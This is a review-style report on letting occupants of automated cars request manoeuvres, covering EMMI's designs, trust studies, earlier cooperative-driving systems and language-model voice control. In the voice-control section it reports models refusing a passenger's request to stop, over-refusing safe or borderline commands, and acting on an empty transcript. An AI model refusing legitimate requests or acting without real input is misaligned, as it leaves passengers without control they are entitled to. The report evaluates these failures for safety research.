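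Oetermann and colleagues base their claim about people who never override on Schaefer and Straub (2016), *Will passengers trust driverless vehicles?*, a paper about removing the steering wheel and pedals. Its topic is by far the closest to the claim, but Oetermann and colleagues give the result in one sentence, with no sample, design or effect size, which is a thin basis for the most important step in their argument.

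Other research is suggestive at best. According to the University of Michigan-Dearborn, a study by Waung and McAuslan points to a paradox in which consumers might most trust a car that manufacturers may not want to build, one similar to a Level 3 car. Shan Bao, a human factors specialist at the university, said that some manufacturers were thinking of skipping Level 3 because people may not react quickly enough after a long period of inattention. If the paradox holds, the chance to take over reassures people even though using it may put them at risk.

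*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, gives more detail on how an override might support trust. The researchers asked whether the car's behaviour responded to its driver's reasons, for example by braking when the driver saw a reason to brake. Some participants trusted the car even when it failed to do this and made them feel unsafe. The researchers attributed this to the relaxed experience and to how easy it was to take over. Participants also trusted the car more during lane changes, when they could see which way it was about to move and could confirm the manoeuvre.

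These drivers could take over and sometimes did, so the study covers overrides that people use. It also has no comparison group without an override. *When Three Share the Ride* has the same limit. In this virtual-reality study, 36 people in groups of three experienced both automated and manual driving at different levels of urgency. Switching from automated to manual driving changes who is driving, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of an unused option.

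### A human driver or an automated one

If losing control were the whole problem, passengers should feel much the same whether a person or a computer was driving, since they control the car in neither case. Hartwich, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) tested this in *In the Passenger Seat*. Fifty people sat in the passenger seat of a driving simulator for two drives with the same track and manoeuvres, one driven by a human and the other by the automation, in random order.

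Participants rated the automated drive lower on every aspect of the experience: perceived safety, understanding, comfort and enjoyment. Based on a questionnaire they completed before the drives, 26 had lower trust in automation and 24 had higher trust. The higher-trust group felt safer and more comfortable, while the lower-trust group accepted the system less and wanted more information during the drive.

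The car moved the same way in both drives and the participants were passengers both times, so neither the car's movements nor their own loss of control can explain the difference between the drives. The participants' beliefs about who was driving did differ, and perhaps so did their expectations of that driver. A passenger assumes that a human driver has seen the lorry, also wants to survive the journey and will slow down if asked.

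That last point is a better argument for requests than the evidence on overrides, though it is speculative. People in a taxi or a friend's car rarely want to grab the wheel, but they can still ask the driver to leave a bit more room. This is consistent with participants' wishes for a pleasant automated drive, which included adjustments to the driving style as well as better information. Letting passengers ask an automated car for changes would give them an option they already have with human drivers.

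### When users want to step in

The trust-damaging situations that EMMI collected suggest when a user might want such influence. The researchers analysed 35 publications and found only five highly relevant, because most of the others were about takeovers or the path the car takes. They therefore also interviewed 12 people about their journeys as passengers. Three could not think of any uneasy moments. The other nine, aged 21 to 71, described 22 situations, 17 of them in private cars.

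| Situation | In the literature | In the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | Yes | Yes |
| Motorway roadworks | Yes | Yes |
| Narrowing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyclists and pedestrians | Yes | Yes, in city traffic |
| Merging lanes | Yes | No |
| Junctions, roundabouts, slip roads | Yes | No |
| Large vehicles such as lorries | Yes | No |
| High speed | No | Yes |
| Tight manoeuvres, such as close overtaking | No | Yes |

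RWTH Aachen University also listed conditions that can confuse a car's sensors or software. Some match what makes people uneasy, such as poor visibility and tight bends. Lane markings in different colours, which the software may misread, are also common at roadworks. Others, such as a bike rack covering a sensor or a displaced bumper, would probably not worry a passenger. Unease is therefore a poor but not useless guide to when the car needs help.

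The researchers initially left the car's own manoeuvres out of their literature search because they assumed that Level 4 and 5 cars would not normally drive in a highly dynamic way. But people also want to intervene when a car is too timid, as the professional assessors on Dutch roads did when their car left large gaps, so a list of frightening situations misses users who are just impatient.

#### An hour in a car that seemed to drive itself

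Between May and July 2023, the EMMI researchers tested their list on real roads around Aachen in a Wizard-of-Oz study. Participants sat in the driver's seat of a car with imitation lidar sensors on its roof. A person behind a partition in the front passenger seat drove the car with a joystick for the steering and a second set of pedals, while posing as a safety driver who would step in if the prototype failed. Sixty of the 62 participants produced usable data, and only two suspected that a person was driving.

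The route covered 31.6 kilometres of town, country road and motorway, and took about an hour. At twelve points, participants rated their trust and distrust from 1 to 7 and explained their ratings aloud. Afterwards, they rated how much they had distrusted the car in each type of situation on the list.

Distrust was significantly below the midpoint of the scale in every listed situation, although the researchers had expected it to be above. Trust rose and distrust fell during the drive, but all participants met the situations in the same order, so the effect of getting used to the car cannot be separated from the effect of the situations themselves.

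Some features of the study probably kept distrust low. The drivers were told to imitate an automated car and drove defensively, so they did not provoke difficult situations. The supposed safety driver and the experimenter also stayed calm, which may have given participants the impression that everything was under control, according to RWTH Aachen University. If so, the participants were relying on someone else to intervene if needed, much like the people in Adelaide who wanted a chaperone.

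When the researchers asked what would have reduced their distrust, nine participants mentioned an unobstructed view of the traffic, seven a navigation or route display, six feedback on what the sensors had detected, and six a way to influence the car. Six out of 60 is not many, though the true level of interest could be higher because people may not think of a control they have never seen. Still, on this evidence, users wanted to see what was happening at least as much as they wanted to change it.

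A smaller EMMI survey also suggests that a clear view matters. Seventeen people with experience of automated driving watched a simulated journey both on a television in a seating mock-up and through a virtual-reality headset. They rated junctions, a pedestrian crossing, joining the motorway and roadworks as especially critical for trust. Although the headset gave them no more control than the television, six of the eight situations seemed more critical on television, mainly, according to the researchers, because viewers could not look around.

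### Is the feeling of control an illusion?

Glass and Singer's button helped people who never pressed it, and for them a button connected to nothing would have worked just as well. This is awkward for any control meant to make users feel in control, because a manufacturer could produce that feeling without giving them any influence.

Users would then be making a mistake that psychologists call the illusion of control, which Ellen Langer described in 1975 as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the facts justify. In one of her experiments, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Those who had chosen their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96, although choosing did not affect the odds.

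A user of indirect guidance could make the same mistake by overestimating how often the car will grant a request, or by believing that a granted request has made them safer. Moving thirty centimetres away from a lorry that the car was already tracking may not make the user any safer. At Level 3, a falsely reassured user might be slower to respond when the car needs them.

Overrides can also give users a false sense of safety. A wheel and pedals give users influence over the car, and the Tesla users were right that they could take over. But people tend to overestimate how well they would drive afterwards. After twenty minutes of reading, a driver may temporarily drive worse, so being able to grab the wheel may protect them less than they think.

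Defenders of indirect guidance can reply that comfort is worth having for its own sake. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to slow down on an empty road may gain no measurable safety, but nobody thinks the driver deceives them by agreeing. Similarly, a user who can have the car move away from a lorry they dislike has a more pleasant journey, and their wish changes what the car does. Autonomy, unlike safety, can improve simply because the car did what the user wanted.

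This defence works only if users know that the car can reject their commands and roughly how often it will. They also need to know that the stick is there for their comfort and that the car does not depend on them to avoid the lorry. A dummy control fails this test even if nobody discovers it, and a working control can fail it if advertising presents it as a safety feature.

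## How else have drivers commanded a car without steering it?

Systems before EMMI also separated choosing a manoeuvre from performing it. Since the early 2000s, researchers have let people command cars through touchscreens, sticks, grip-sensitive controls, pointing and, most recently, ordinary speech. Most early designs were for drivers who were watching the road and could judge whether a lane change made sense. Someone reading a magazine cannot judge that, so the findings only partly apply to Level 4.

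### Conduct-by-Wire

Researchers at TU Darmstadt introduced Conduct-by-Wire in 2006. The driver commands a manoeuvre, such as a lane change to the left, and the car carries it out. From April 2008 to April 2010, the researchers studied whether people could control a car this way on motorways and found that they could, according to the university's project summary, *Conduct-by-Wire 2*. A follow-up project extended the concept to country roads and towns and developed better ways of entering commands.

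In one approach, the driver picks a manoeuvre from a catalogue and sets parameters such as the speed. *How to conduct a car?* (Kauer, Schreiber and Bruder, 2010) works through a lane change to the right as an example, covering how the car behaves and what it displays.

Walch, Baumann and colleagues (2017) explain in *Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles* that Conduct-by-Wire is meant for a driver who is in the loop. The automation steers and controls the speed, while the driver follows the traffic, chooses the manoeuvres and is responsible for those choices. The driver therefore bases each command on their own view of the road, which isn't necessary for an EMMI request.

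Weiss and Gerdes argue in *Follow My Lead* that a driver who only enters a command now and then can fall out of the loop. If they are right, Conduct-by-Wire depends on the driver's attention but does little to maintain it.

In the first version, drivers entered commands on a touchscreen with manoeuvre buttons at the steering wheel, and they looked at it longer and more often than at ordinary controls. *Comparison of two human-machine interfaces for cooperative maneuver-based driving* reports a simulator test in which 29 people used both a touch display and gesture recognition. They glanced at the display significantly more often when using touch, but made no input errors with it. Gestures let them keep their eyes on the road, but led to significantly more errors. The researchers did not conclude that either interface was better overall.

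At Level 4, a touch display would probably work better than gestures. Users do not have to watch the road, so they lose little by glancing at a screen, whereas a misread gesture still makes the car do something they did not want.

The Darmstadt researchers responded with pieDrive, which separates the display from the input. A head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road, shows the available manoeuvres on a semicircle, ordered by the direction in which the car would move. The driver touches the centre of a touchpad near the armrest, drags a finger in the direction of the manoeuvre on the semicircle and lifts it to confirm.

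*User acceptance of cooperative maneuver-based driving*, which summarises three studies, found almost all participants willing to use Conduct-by-Wire for routine trips such as commuting. Some drivers would not use such a highly automated system at all.

### H-Mode

A horse can follow a path with little guidance, and its rider can take up the reins at any time. Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed this relationship as a model for vehicle automation in a 2003 NASA report, and the H-Mode driving system grew out of their proposal. In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues describe a prototype with three modes and a stick that senses the driver's grip and can push back against the hand.

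| Mode | What the driver does | What the automation does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight rein | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Adds a small assisting force | Driver |
| Loose rein | Chooses manoeuvres and adjusts the speed, gap and lane position | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Driver and automation |
| Secured rein | May do something else | Chooses and performs manoeuvres | Automation |

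Drivers can change mode by how they grip the stick. A firm grip selects tight rein and a light grip selects loose rein. Letting go selects secured rein, if the road is certified for it, and the automation then has full control and responsibility. The system tries not to return control to a driver who isn't ready. If the driver presses the tight-rein button without touching the stick, the car gives a warning and holds off on changing mode.

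In loose rein, the driver makes a small steering, accelerating or braking movement, and the car matches it to a manoeuvre. A movement to the left, for example, can mean a change to the left lane. The head-up display then shows the car's planned path, so that the driver can react if the car has matched the movement to the wrong manoeuvre. The automation also scores each manoeuvre possible at that moment on its advantages and disadvantages, and suggests the one with the highest score.

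In an emergency, the driver can steer or brake against the automation and get most of the control back. But if the car is approaching an obstacle fast and the driver does nothing, the automation first warns them through the stick, then pushes against their hand, and finally cuts off their input and brakes or swerves by itself.

Twenty people aged 19 to 34 tried the prototype on a simulated three-lane motorway. They rated the division of control in loose rein the most comfortable, at 6.1 out of 7 on average. They felt safer in loose rein than in tight rein, where they steered, and enjoyed having more to do than in secured rein.

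This gives some support to the idea that people like to choose manoeuvres without performing them, but loose rein is a mode for attentive drivers. Only secured rein resembles Level 4, and in that mode the automation chose the manoeuvres while the driver could adjust the speed on a touchscreen. Indirect guidance lets drivers choose manoeuvres, as in loose rein, with their hands off the wheel, as in secured rein. The participants did not try that combination.

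Having several modes can also cause mode confusion. Participants rated their awareness of the current mode at 5.35 out of 7 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.93, so some must have been much less sure.

### Indirect shared control

*Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* (2014) treats Conduct-by-Wire and H-Mode as two forms of cooperative guidance and control, in which a human and a highly automated vehicle drive together. The human and vehicle cooperate mainly on the guidance layer in Conduct-by-Wire, and on the stabilisation layer as well in H-Mode.

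"Indirect shared control" sounds like another name for indirect guidance but is almost its opposite, because the driver never stops steering. Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, designed it for steer-by-wire cars, which have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. A controller can therefore change the driver's input before it reaches the road wheels. In its simplest form, the final steering input is a weighted average:

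*u* = *w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *a*

Here *d* is the angle the driver turns the wheel to, *a* is the angle the automation would choose, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the driver's share of the authority. The driver has full control at *w* = 1, and the car drives itself at *w* = 0. If *w* is 0.4 and the driver turns the wheel to 20 degrees when the automation would choose 5, the car steers as if the wheel were at 11 degrees. To make the car steer as if the wheel were at 20 degrees, the driver has to turn it to 42.5.

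Li and colleagues assume that drivers learn this relationship with practice and adjust their steering to it. They also propose that the controller monitor the driver's intentions and shift the weights to match, so that a driver who sees a problem the automation cannot handle gets more authority. They tested the scheme only in simulations with a mathematical model of a driver, so it is unclear whether real people would adapt as well.

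In the more common haptic form of shared control, the driver feels the automation's pull on the steering wheel and can resist it by stiffening their arms, whereas in indirect shared control the driver feels no such pull. Drivers cannot read while using either form.

Weiss and Gerdes tried to combine shared control with a choice of manoeuvres. They modelled their approach on partner dancing, with the driver leading and the car following. The car continuously plans each available manoeuvre, such as following the vehicle ahead or passing it, and compares the plans with the driver's steering, pedal and indicator inputs. It then helps with the manoeuvre whose plan best matches those inputs.

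In a demonstration on a California racetrack with virtual traffic, the driver had to steer left a couple of times, against resistance from the wheel, before the car switched from following to passing. When the driver used the indicator first, much smaller movements were enough. Inferring a driver's intention from steering is evidently harder than letting the driver signal it, and a request made with a stick or button avoids the need to infer it.

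### Approving what the car proposes

In approval designs, the car proposes a manoeuvre and the user accepts or rejects it. Researchers developed them for situations that the automation cannot handle alone, for example when a van ahead blocks the car's sensors and it cannot detect whether the oncoming lane is free. If the user judges that the lane is free and approves, the car overtakes. The user does not have to take over driving, but the safety logic of indirect guidance is reversed, because the user, who may be able to see more, checks the automation's proposal.

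Walch, Baumann and colleagues tested three ways of approving a manoeuvre on a touchscreen. Eighteen people, three of them without a driving licence, played a quiz on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. The car asked for help with overtaking a slow car, overtaking a stationary one, and joining a priority road at a T-junction. In one version, a single tap started the manoeuvre. In another, participants first chose to plan it and then confirmed that the lane was free. In the third, the button became active only after a countdown of 3.5 to 6 seconds. Before the overtakes, a spoken message told participants "you are responsible for the maneuver".

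In about 79% of the 162 runs, participants said they would not have preferred to drive the manoeuvre themselves. Fifteen of the 18 found the single tap the most self-explanatory, although most thought the confirmation step was more suitable for overtaking. Usability and workload ratings were almost the same for all three versions.

Participants approved six manoeuvres that they should not have. Two led to head-on collisions, two were overtakes without a clear view of the road, which the car finished just in time, and two were attempts to join the priority road in front of traffic, which participants cancelled. Four of these errors happened with the single tap, two with the countdown and none with the confirmation step. With 54 runs per version, the difference between four errors and none could be due to chance, so the result is a good reason to test confirmation further but does not prove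 that it works.

These participants had been absorbed in a quiz, which makes the study more relevant to Level 4 than most of the work on Conduct-by-Wire. The simulated car had no safety functions of its own, so nothing checked the safety judgements they made after glancing up, and some of those judgements led to collisions.

In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen, Figalová and Baumann (2022) tested Sneak Peek, a function that let users move an automated car sideways within its lane to see past the vehicle ahead before deciding whether to approve an overtake. Twenty-seven people rode in a simulated Level 4 car at 100 km/h on a country road and repeatedly came up behind a van travelling at 70 km/h. The car offered to overtake when it was 45 metres from the van. Participants tried two interfaces, nine times each. With one, they shifted the car by turning the steering wheel and approved the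 overtake with the indicator. With the other, they used a slider and a button on a touchscreen.

| | Wheel and indicator | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to approve | 6.9 seconds | 14.3 seconds |
| Gaze on the road before approving | 97% | 77% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 87.7 | 80.3 |
| Participants who preferred it overall | 19 | 4 |

The familiar controls were faster and kept participants' eyes on the road, but 15 participants preferred the touchscreen button for the approval itself, some because the indicator already has another function. Trust and acceptance did not differ significantly between the interfaces.

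Participants used Sneak Peek in 83% of cases, and more often when the van blocked more of their view. The function resembles EMMI's request to drive off-centre, since in both the user chooses a position and the car keeps it within the lane. But EMMI's user moves away from a lorry to feel better, while Pichen and colleagues' participants moved to gather information that the car lacked.

Participants accepted almost 98% of the proposals, and five of the resulting overtakes ended in a collision or forced an oncoming vehicle to slow down. Pichen and colleagues consider this rare and conclude that the drivers acted responsibly. But five in about 475 is roughly 1%, which would be an alarming rate on a real road, even allowing for the risks people take in a simulator. The researchers call the approach non-critical because a user who ignores a proposal loses only time, but a user who mistakenly approves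 one can cause a fatal crash.

### Gestures on the wheel and in the air

The German project Vorreiter, which began in 2016, applied the horse-and-rider idea to the steering wheel. *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of gestures. In one, the user pushes or twists the wheel in the direction they want to go. In the other, they swipe a finger along its touch-sensitive rim.

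The car keeps checking which manoeuvres are possible and shows them to the user, who chooses one with a gesture. It carries out the manoeuvre only if it judges it safe and legal at the current automation level. The user can abort by breaking off the gesture or making the opposite one. At Level 2, the driver still has to watch the road and is responsible for the driving. At Levels 3 and 4, the automation drives and checks the gesture, which makes this the closest of the older designs to indirect guidance.

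Twenty-six people aged 19 to 64 tested both sets of gestures at both levels, along with manual driving, in sessions of about four hours. Most of the time, the car either carried out the intended manoeuvre or correctly rejected it as unsafe. Its errors were more often missed or wrongly rejected gestures than unintended manoeuvres. The exception was swiping to change speed at Level 2, which triggered a relatively large number of unintended manoeuvres.

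Gestures worked worse at Level 2 because drivers used the wheel both to steer and to make gestures. They had to keep at least one hand on it, and the sensors sometimes registered that hand as part of a gesture. If they twisted the wheel too gently, the car did not recognise the gesture but still followed the steering, so it drifted slowly into the next lane. This could not happen at Levels 3 and 4, where the wheel no longer steered the car directly. On this point the findings favour indirect guidance, because a request cannot register as steering if the input device does not steer the car.

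Participants preferred pushing and twisting to swiping and, at Levels 3 and 4, to driving manually. These preferences may not hold on a real motorway, because the simulator did not move and the wheel gave no feedback from the road.

In *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars*, Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass (2019) point out that passengers of a driverless car may not face forward, and suggest voice commands and mid-air gestures. They also note that the car has to show which manoeuvres are available, since it can only pull over where there is somewhere to stop. They raised these as research questions and did not measure how voice, touch and gestures compare.

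In *A Novel Human-Machine Collaboration Approach for Autonomous Driving with Hand Gesture-based Guidance*, Zhang, Hu and Lv let people point at the road through the windscreen. A fist marks an obstacle, an index finger marks a destination, and the whole forearm traces a path. A camera reads the gesture, and the display shows where on the road it points. The car treats the gesture as a suggestion and remains responsible for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules.

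The fist gesture could help a car that has missed an obstacle. In Zhang, Hu and Lv's simulator experiment, the car could not detect the obstacles and had to rely on the person pointing. Compared with manual driving, pointing reduced forearm muscle activity by about 22%, and the calculated collision risk did not differ significantly. Mental workload did not fall, because participants had to monitor the car and the traffic the whole time. A user who is reading can't do this, and so can't warn the car about obstacles.

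### Spoken wishes

The earlier designs gave users a fixed list of commands. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, let people use their own words. *LLM4AD* (2024) describes Talk2Drive, a system in which a driver might complain that the car is too aggressive. Speech recognition turns the complaint into text, which goes to GPT-4 on remote servers along with the car's speed, the speed limit, the weather and a record of that driver's earlier requests. GPT-4 then writes a few lines of code that set, for example, a lower target speed and how far ahead the steering aims.

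Conventional driving software controls the car. The system checks that the code has a valid format and that the values are feasible and safe before it accepts the new settings. For example, it blocks code that would move the car left from the leftmost lane.

*LLM4AD* also shows why this separation matters. In a simulator benchmark of driving code written by language models, the best version of GPT-4 completed 92.7% of the tasks but collided in 0.9%. In one example, the code checked for stationary vehicles only within 5 metres, so it let the car start with one 6.8 metres ahead.

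Seven drivers tried Talk2Drive in a Lexus, mostly on a proving ground in Indiana. Its language model took 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to respond, which the researchers consider acceptable for a request such as driving more cautiously but far too slow for emergency braking.

#### Fewer takeovers on a test track

*On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller model that runs in the car and also takes camera images of the road as input. It outputs six numbers that determine how strongly the car corrects its speed and how closely it follows its path. The model took 1.6 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 22 metres. GPT-4o took about 5 seconds over the internet.

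Seven people gave spoken instructions while the car accelerated, changed lanes and turned left on a test track. They made each trip twice, once with the language model and once with a conventional controller on default settings, without being told which was which. Someone sat in the driver's seat throughout, ready to take over.

| Wording of the instruction | Takeovers with default settings | Takeovers with the language model |
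|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19.44% (7 of 36) | 5.56% (2 of 36) |
| Moderately direct | 12.12% (4 of 33) | 6.06% (2 of 33) |
| Indirect | 36.11% (13 of 36) | 8.33% (3 of 36) |

Cui and colleagues report only percentages, so the counts in brackets are the smallest that match them. They add up to 105 trips with each system, which fits seven people each giving five instructions in each of three scenarios. If these counts are right, takeovers fell from 24 to 7.

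This is the kind of exchange that indirect guidance aims for. But the default controller ignored what participants said, so the comparison shows that people take over less from a car that responds to them than from one that does not. It did not test whether speech works better than a stick. The participants were all between 23 and 30. When changing lanes, the car had a slightly shorter time to collision with the language model than with the default settings (2.15 seconds against 2.44).

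#### Delays and misheard words

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) assessed Talk2Drive from a safety engineering perspective. They ran its software outside a car, spoke 30 commands into a laptop and compared four language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to output. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash, which generates reasoning before its answer, once took 105 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car would travel almost 3 kilometres in that time.

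Some errors were worse than the delays. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Stop here please" with a refusal. When someone asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, the speech recognition in the Claude run returned nothing, and the model chose to change to the left lane. In another run, the speech recognition turned an English sentence into Welsh, but the system still issued a command, which happened to be the right one.

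Thirty commands are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and Feakins and colleagues aimed only to show that they can happen. Newer models now outperform the four they tested, and the refusal came from the oldest of those. The problem of the empty transcript is more lasting, because a better language model does not help if it receives no words and the system lets it act anyway.

*Jev with Foresight* (2026) shows how much engineers can reduce the delay. Its specialised model, Jev, had a median response time of 136 milliseconds, compared with 1.49 seconds for GPT-6 luna, a general-purpose model. Both blocked all 23 unsafe commands in a test set. Jev also let through all 105 safe ones, while GPT-6 luna blocked about 4% of them and refused 37% of the borderline commands. With only 23 unsafe commands tested, a model that blocked them all could still miss up to about 12% of unsafe commands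 in the long run. The test also measured how well the models understood commands, not whether the next lane was free.

#### Who checks the request?

Some newer systems ask passengers to check how their requests have been interpreted. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an assistant for an automated taxi that reduces every request to driving faster, driving more carefully or stopping, and asks the passenger to confirm before the car changes anything. This would catch a misheard word but add another exchange when someone urgently wants to stop.

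Others leave the safety check to the language model. In an experiment in *Vision and Language* (2026), researchers told a driving model to follow the passenger's instruction by default, but to choose the safest alternative and give a reason if following it would be unsafe. This one-sentence instruction sets up indirect guidance, but the same model interprets the request, observes the road and judges the risk. If it misreads the scene, it will probably misjudge the request too. Feakins and colleagues mention a comparison of such plain-text safeguards to "a fox guarding the henhouse". Talk2Drive's separate check is cruder but does not share the language model's mistakes.

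A third approach leaves fast decisions to conventional motion planners. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a language model turns an instruction into a script that determines which of several planners to use and when. The planners run on a faster timescale than the language model, so the system tolerates considerable delays in the model's responses.

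#### Does the car follow the instruction?

A car can appear to obey an instruction when it would have done the same thing anyway. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that passengers' instructions measurably changed the path a model planned in real driving scenes, and that the result depended on how people phrased them. This change alone does not show that the model planned the path passengers requested.

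*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter test for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text directly into driving. The test starts a model twice in exactly the same simulated scene, with two instructions that are both feasible but exclude each other, such as turning left and going straight on. A model that always turns left succeeds half the time if each run counts separately, but never if it has to get both right.

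In the main simulator, 93.2% of successful runs had no successful counterpart with the opposite instruction. One model, Alpamayo 1.5, drove without colliding or leaving the road in reconstructions of real scenes, yet never succeeded at both instructions in a pair. Driving well was therefore not evidence that a model was following instructions. A passenger who asks such a car to turn left may think it turned because of the request when it would have turned left anyway.

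Instructions that take longer to carry out are even harder to test. An earlier dataset, doScenes, pairs passenger instructions with 1,000 recorded driving clips, each 12 seconds long. *doPlan* (2026) links a single instruction to several successive stretches of a route, because a passenger may ask for something that the car can only do later in the journey. The car then has to remember the request and recognise when to act on it.

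## How does the car handle a request, and when does it refuse?

The car has to work out from the user's input which change they want, check the request, and then show the user what it has decided. RWTH Aachen University describes the inputs in detail, down to the force on the steering wheel, but says only that the check keeps the car within safety limits. UN regulations on automated lane changes contain a more specific check, which can be used in place of EMMI's.

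### What users can ask for

The EMMI researchers drew their list of requests from existing assistance systems and user studies to avoid missing anything that might affect trust. The assistance systems provided two manoeuvres (following a vehicle and changing lanes) and three adjustable values (speed, time gap to the vehicle ahead and position within the lane).

Participants in the studies wanted to influence the car's speed, rate of acceleration and position in the lane, and to be able to start overtaking. The researchers added strong acceleration for overtaking and strong braking for situations that feel dangerous to the user. The list doesn't include a request to pull over, which a passenger who feels ill may well want.

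### Why EMMI dropped voice and gestures

The researchers bought an offline speech-control system and found it suitable in principle. They dropped it because, under European design guidelines for in-car systems, speech should only supplement another input method, and because they agreed with Terken and Pfleging that conversations take too long when the chance to act may soon pass. Terken and Pfleging still suggested speech for requests that can wait, and a screen with non-speech sounds for urgent ones.

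Neither reason is decisive. The guidelines rule out a car that accepts only speech, but a car could offer speech as well as a stick. As for time, EMMI's first design made users hold an input for 1.5 seconds, about as long as Talk2Drive's language model took to respond to a spoken wish. Speech is still slower, since the user also has to say the sentence, but the difference is smaller than it first appears.

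The case against gestures is stronger. Someone in a highly automated car may be eating, typing or turning pages, and a camera could mistake these movements for requests. A stick also needs a free hand, but these movements would not operate it. The Darmstadt comparison of touch and gestures also found that the system recognised only about 80% of manoeuvre gestures.

### Requests through the wheel and pedals

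The first design uses controls that drivers already know. This creates a risk of mode confusion, because a user who turns the wheel during automated driving may believe they are steering.

In manual driving, the angle of the steering wheel steers the car. In EMMI, the automation sets that angle during automated driving, and the user cannot change it however hard they push. The car instead measures the torque, or twisting force, that the user applies to the wheel, and treats it as a request in that direction.

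| Input | Request |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 6.5 newton metres on the wheel | Drive off-centre in the lane |
| More than 6.5 newton metres on the wheel | Change lane |
| Pedal pressed 2.5% to 50% | Change the target speed |
| Pedal pressed 51% to 95% | Change the distance to the vehicle ahead |
| Pedal pressed more than 95% | Accelerate or brake hard |

The user has to hold any of these inputs for 1.5 seconds before the car accepts it, which is meant to prevent accidental requests. The delay also lets the foot pass through the lower pedal ranges on its way to the floor without changing the speed or the gap.

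The researchers built two versions of the steering wheel. One turned with the road wheels, so the user could feel and see what the car was doing. The other stayed centred, which makes it easier to apply a precise force. The fixed wheel requires steer-by-wire, which the researchers expect to become common in automated cars anyway.

The target speed keeps rising or falling while the user holds the pedal in the lowest range, as with the buttons of a cruise control. Hard acceleration lasts while the user holds the accelerator fully down, and the car then returns to its previous target speed. When the user releases the brake after braking hard, however, the car keeps its new, lower speed as the target. The researchers chose this difference because it makes the car easier to control and matches ordinary adaptive cruise control.

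Unlike the steering wheel, the pedals don't protect against mode confusion. In manual driving, drivers control speed by how far they press the accelerator, and EMMI also measures how far the user presses it. In EMMI, pressing the pedal halfway gradually changes the target speed, but pressing it a little further changes the following distance, which no pedal does in manual driving.

The locked wheel also has a drawback. If someone tries to swerve away from a lorry drifting towards them, the wheel will not move, and the car will only register a request to change lanes. This is intentional in a Level 4 car. At Level 3, where the user may have to drive again, the car would need some other way to distinguish a request from an override.

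### Requests with a stick

The second design is a small stick with force feedback: motors inside it push back against the user's hand. The stick has no function in manual driving, so users have no habits that could mislead them, and the car can simply measure how far they push it. Users push it sideways to request a change of lane or position, and forwards or backwards to request a change in speed or distance.

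The first 5% of the control's travel in each direction has no effect. Beyond that are two ranges, separated by a jump in resistance that the user has to push through to reach the next request. In the second range, the resistance rises steeply to protect the hardware. Users can therefore feel which request they have selected without looking at a display.

### What the experts criticised

Before testing the designs on ordinary users, the researchers had experts try them in a simulator without motion. They reasoned that experts would find it easier to imagine themselves in the traffic. The aim was to find faults, and trust was left for the final study. The simulation covered five motorway scenarios:

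- Roadworks, or emergency vehicles on the hard shoulder, narrow the lane.
- Another vehicle drives off-centre and narrows the lane.
- A vehicle cuts in, and the car has to slow down sharply.
- A tailgater follows closely.
- A slow vehicle is ahead.

The last scenario was not meant to affect trust. It gave the experts a chance to try out the speed and distance controls.

Most participants were positive about the system and found it intuitive, though one felt overwhelmed by the number of functions. Almost half thought it needed further refinement. RWTH Aachen University gives neither the number of participants nor their ratings, so the study is more useful as a list of faults than as evidence that the system is good.

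There was broad agreement that the thresholds on the wheel and pedals were too high. Requesting a lane change in EMMI's car took 6.5 newton metres of torque, or about 35 newtons at the rim of a 37-centimetre steering wheel. That is about 70% of the 50 newtons that UN vehicle regulations set as the most force a driver should need to override steering assistance (UNECE, 2019).

At the lower end, the threshold of half a newton metre requires less than 3 newtons at the rim, about the weight of a 275-gram magazine. A hand resting on one side of the wheel could easily exceed this for 1.5 seconds. Lowering the thresholds would make requests easier but accidental ones more common. Since the car checks every request, an accidental one should be annoying but not dangerous.

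The experts also found the 1.5-second hold too long, and the simulated car then took too long to respond. The display confirmed that the car had accepted an input, but the confirmation disappeared before the car did anything. The experts wanted it to stay until the car had finished. They also asked for a continuous display of how hard they were pushing, to show how close they were to the next threshold.

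The most substantial criticism concerned the three pedal ranges, because speed and following distance depend on each other. If the target speed is 130 km/h but a lorry ahead is travelling at 90, the car follows at 90, and lowering the target to 120 has no visible effect. The researchers decided to merge the speed and distance ranges. A light press would then change whichever value was governing the car at that moment, the distance behind a lorry or the speed on an open road.

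Several experts would have preferred buttons or switches on the steering wheel instead of the pedals, as in ordinary adaptive cruise control. This seems sensible because someone is less likely to press a button by accident than to lean on a wheel or rest a foot on a pedal. A button should therefore need to be held for much less time.

### Is there room to change lanes?

Suppose a user's car is travelling at 110 km/h, and the user asks it to move one lane to the left. Another car is approaching from behind in that lane at 130 km/h. Whether the automation should grant the request depends mainly on how far back the other car is.

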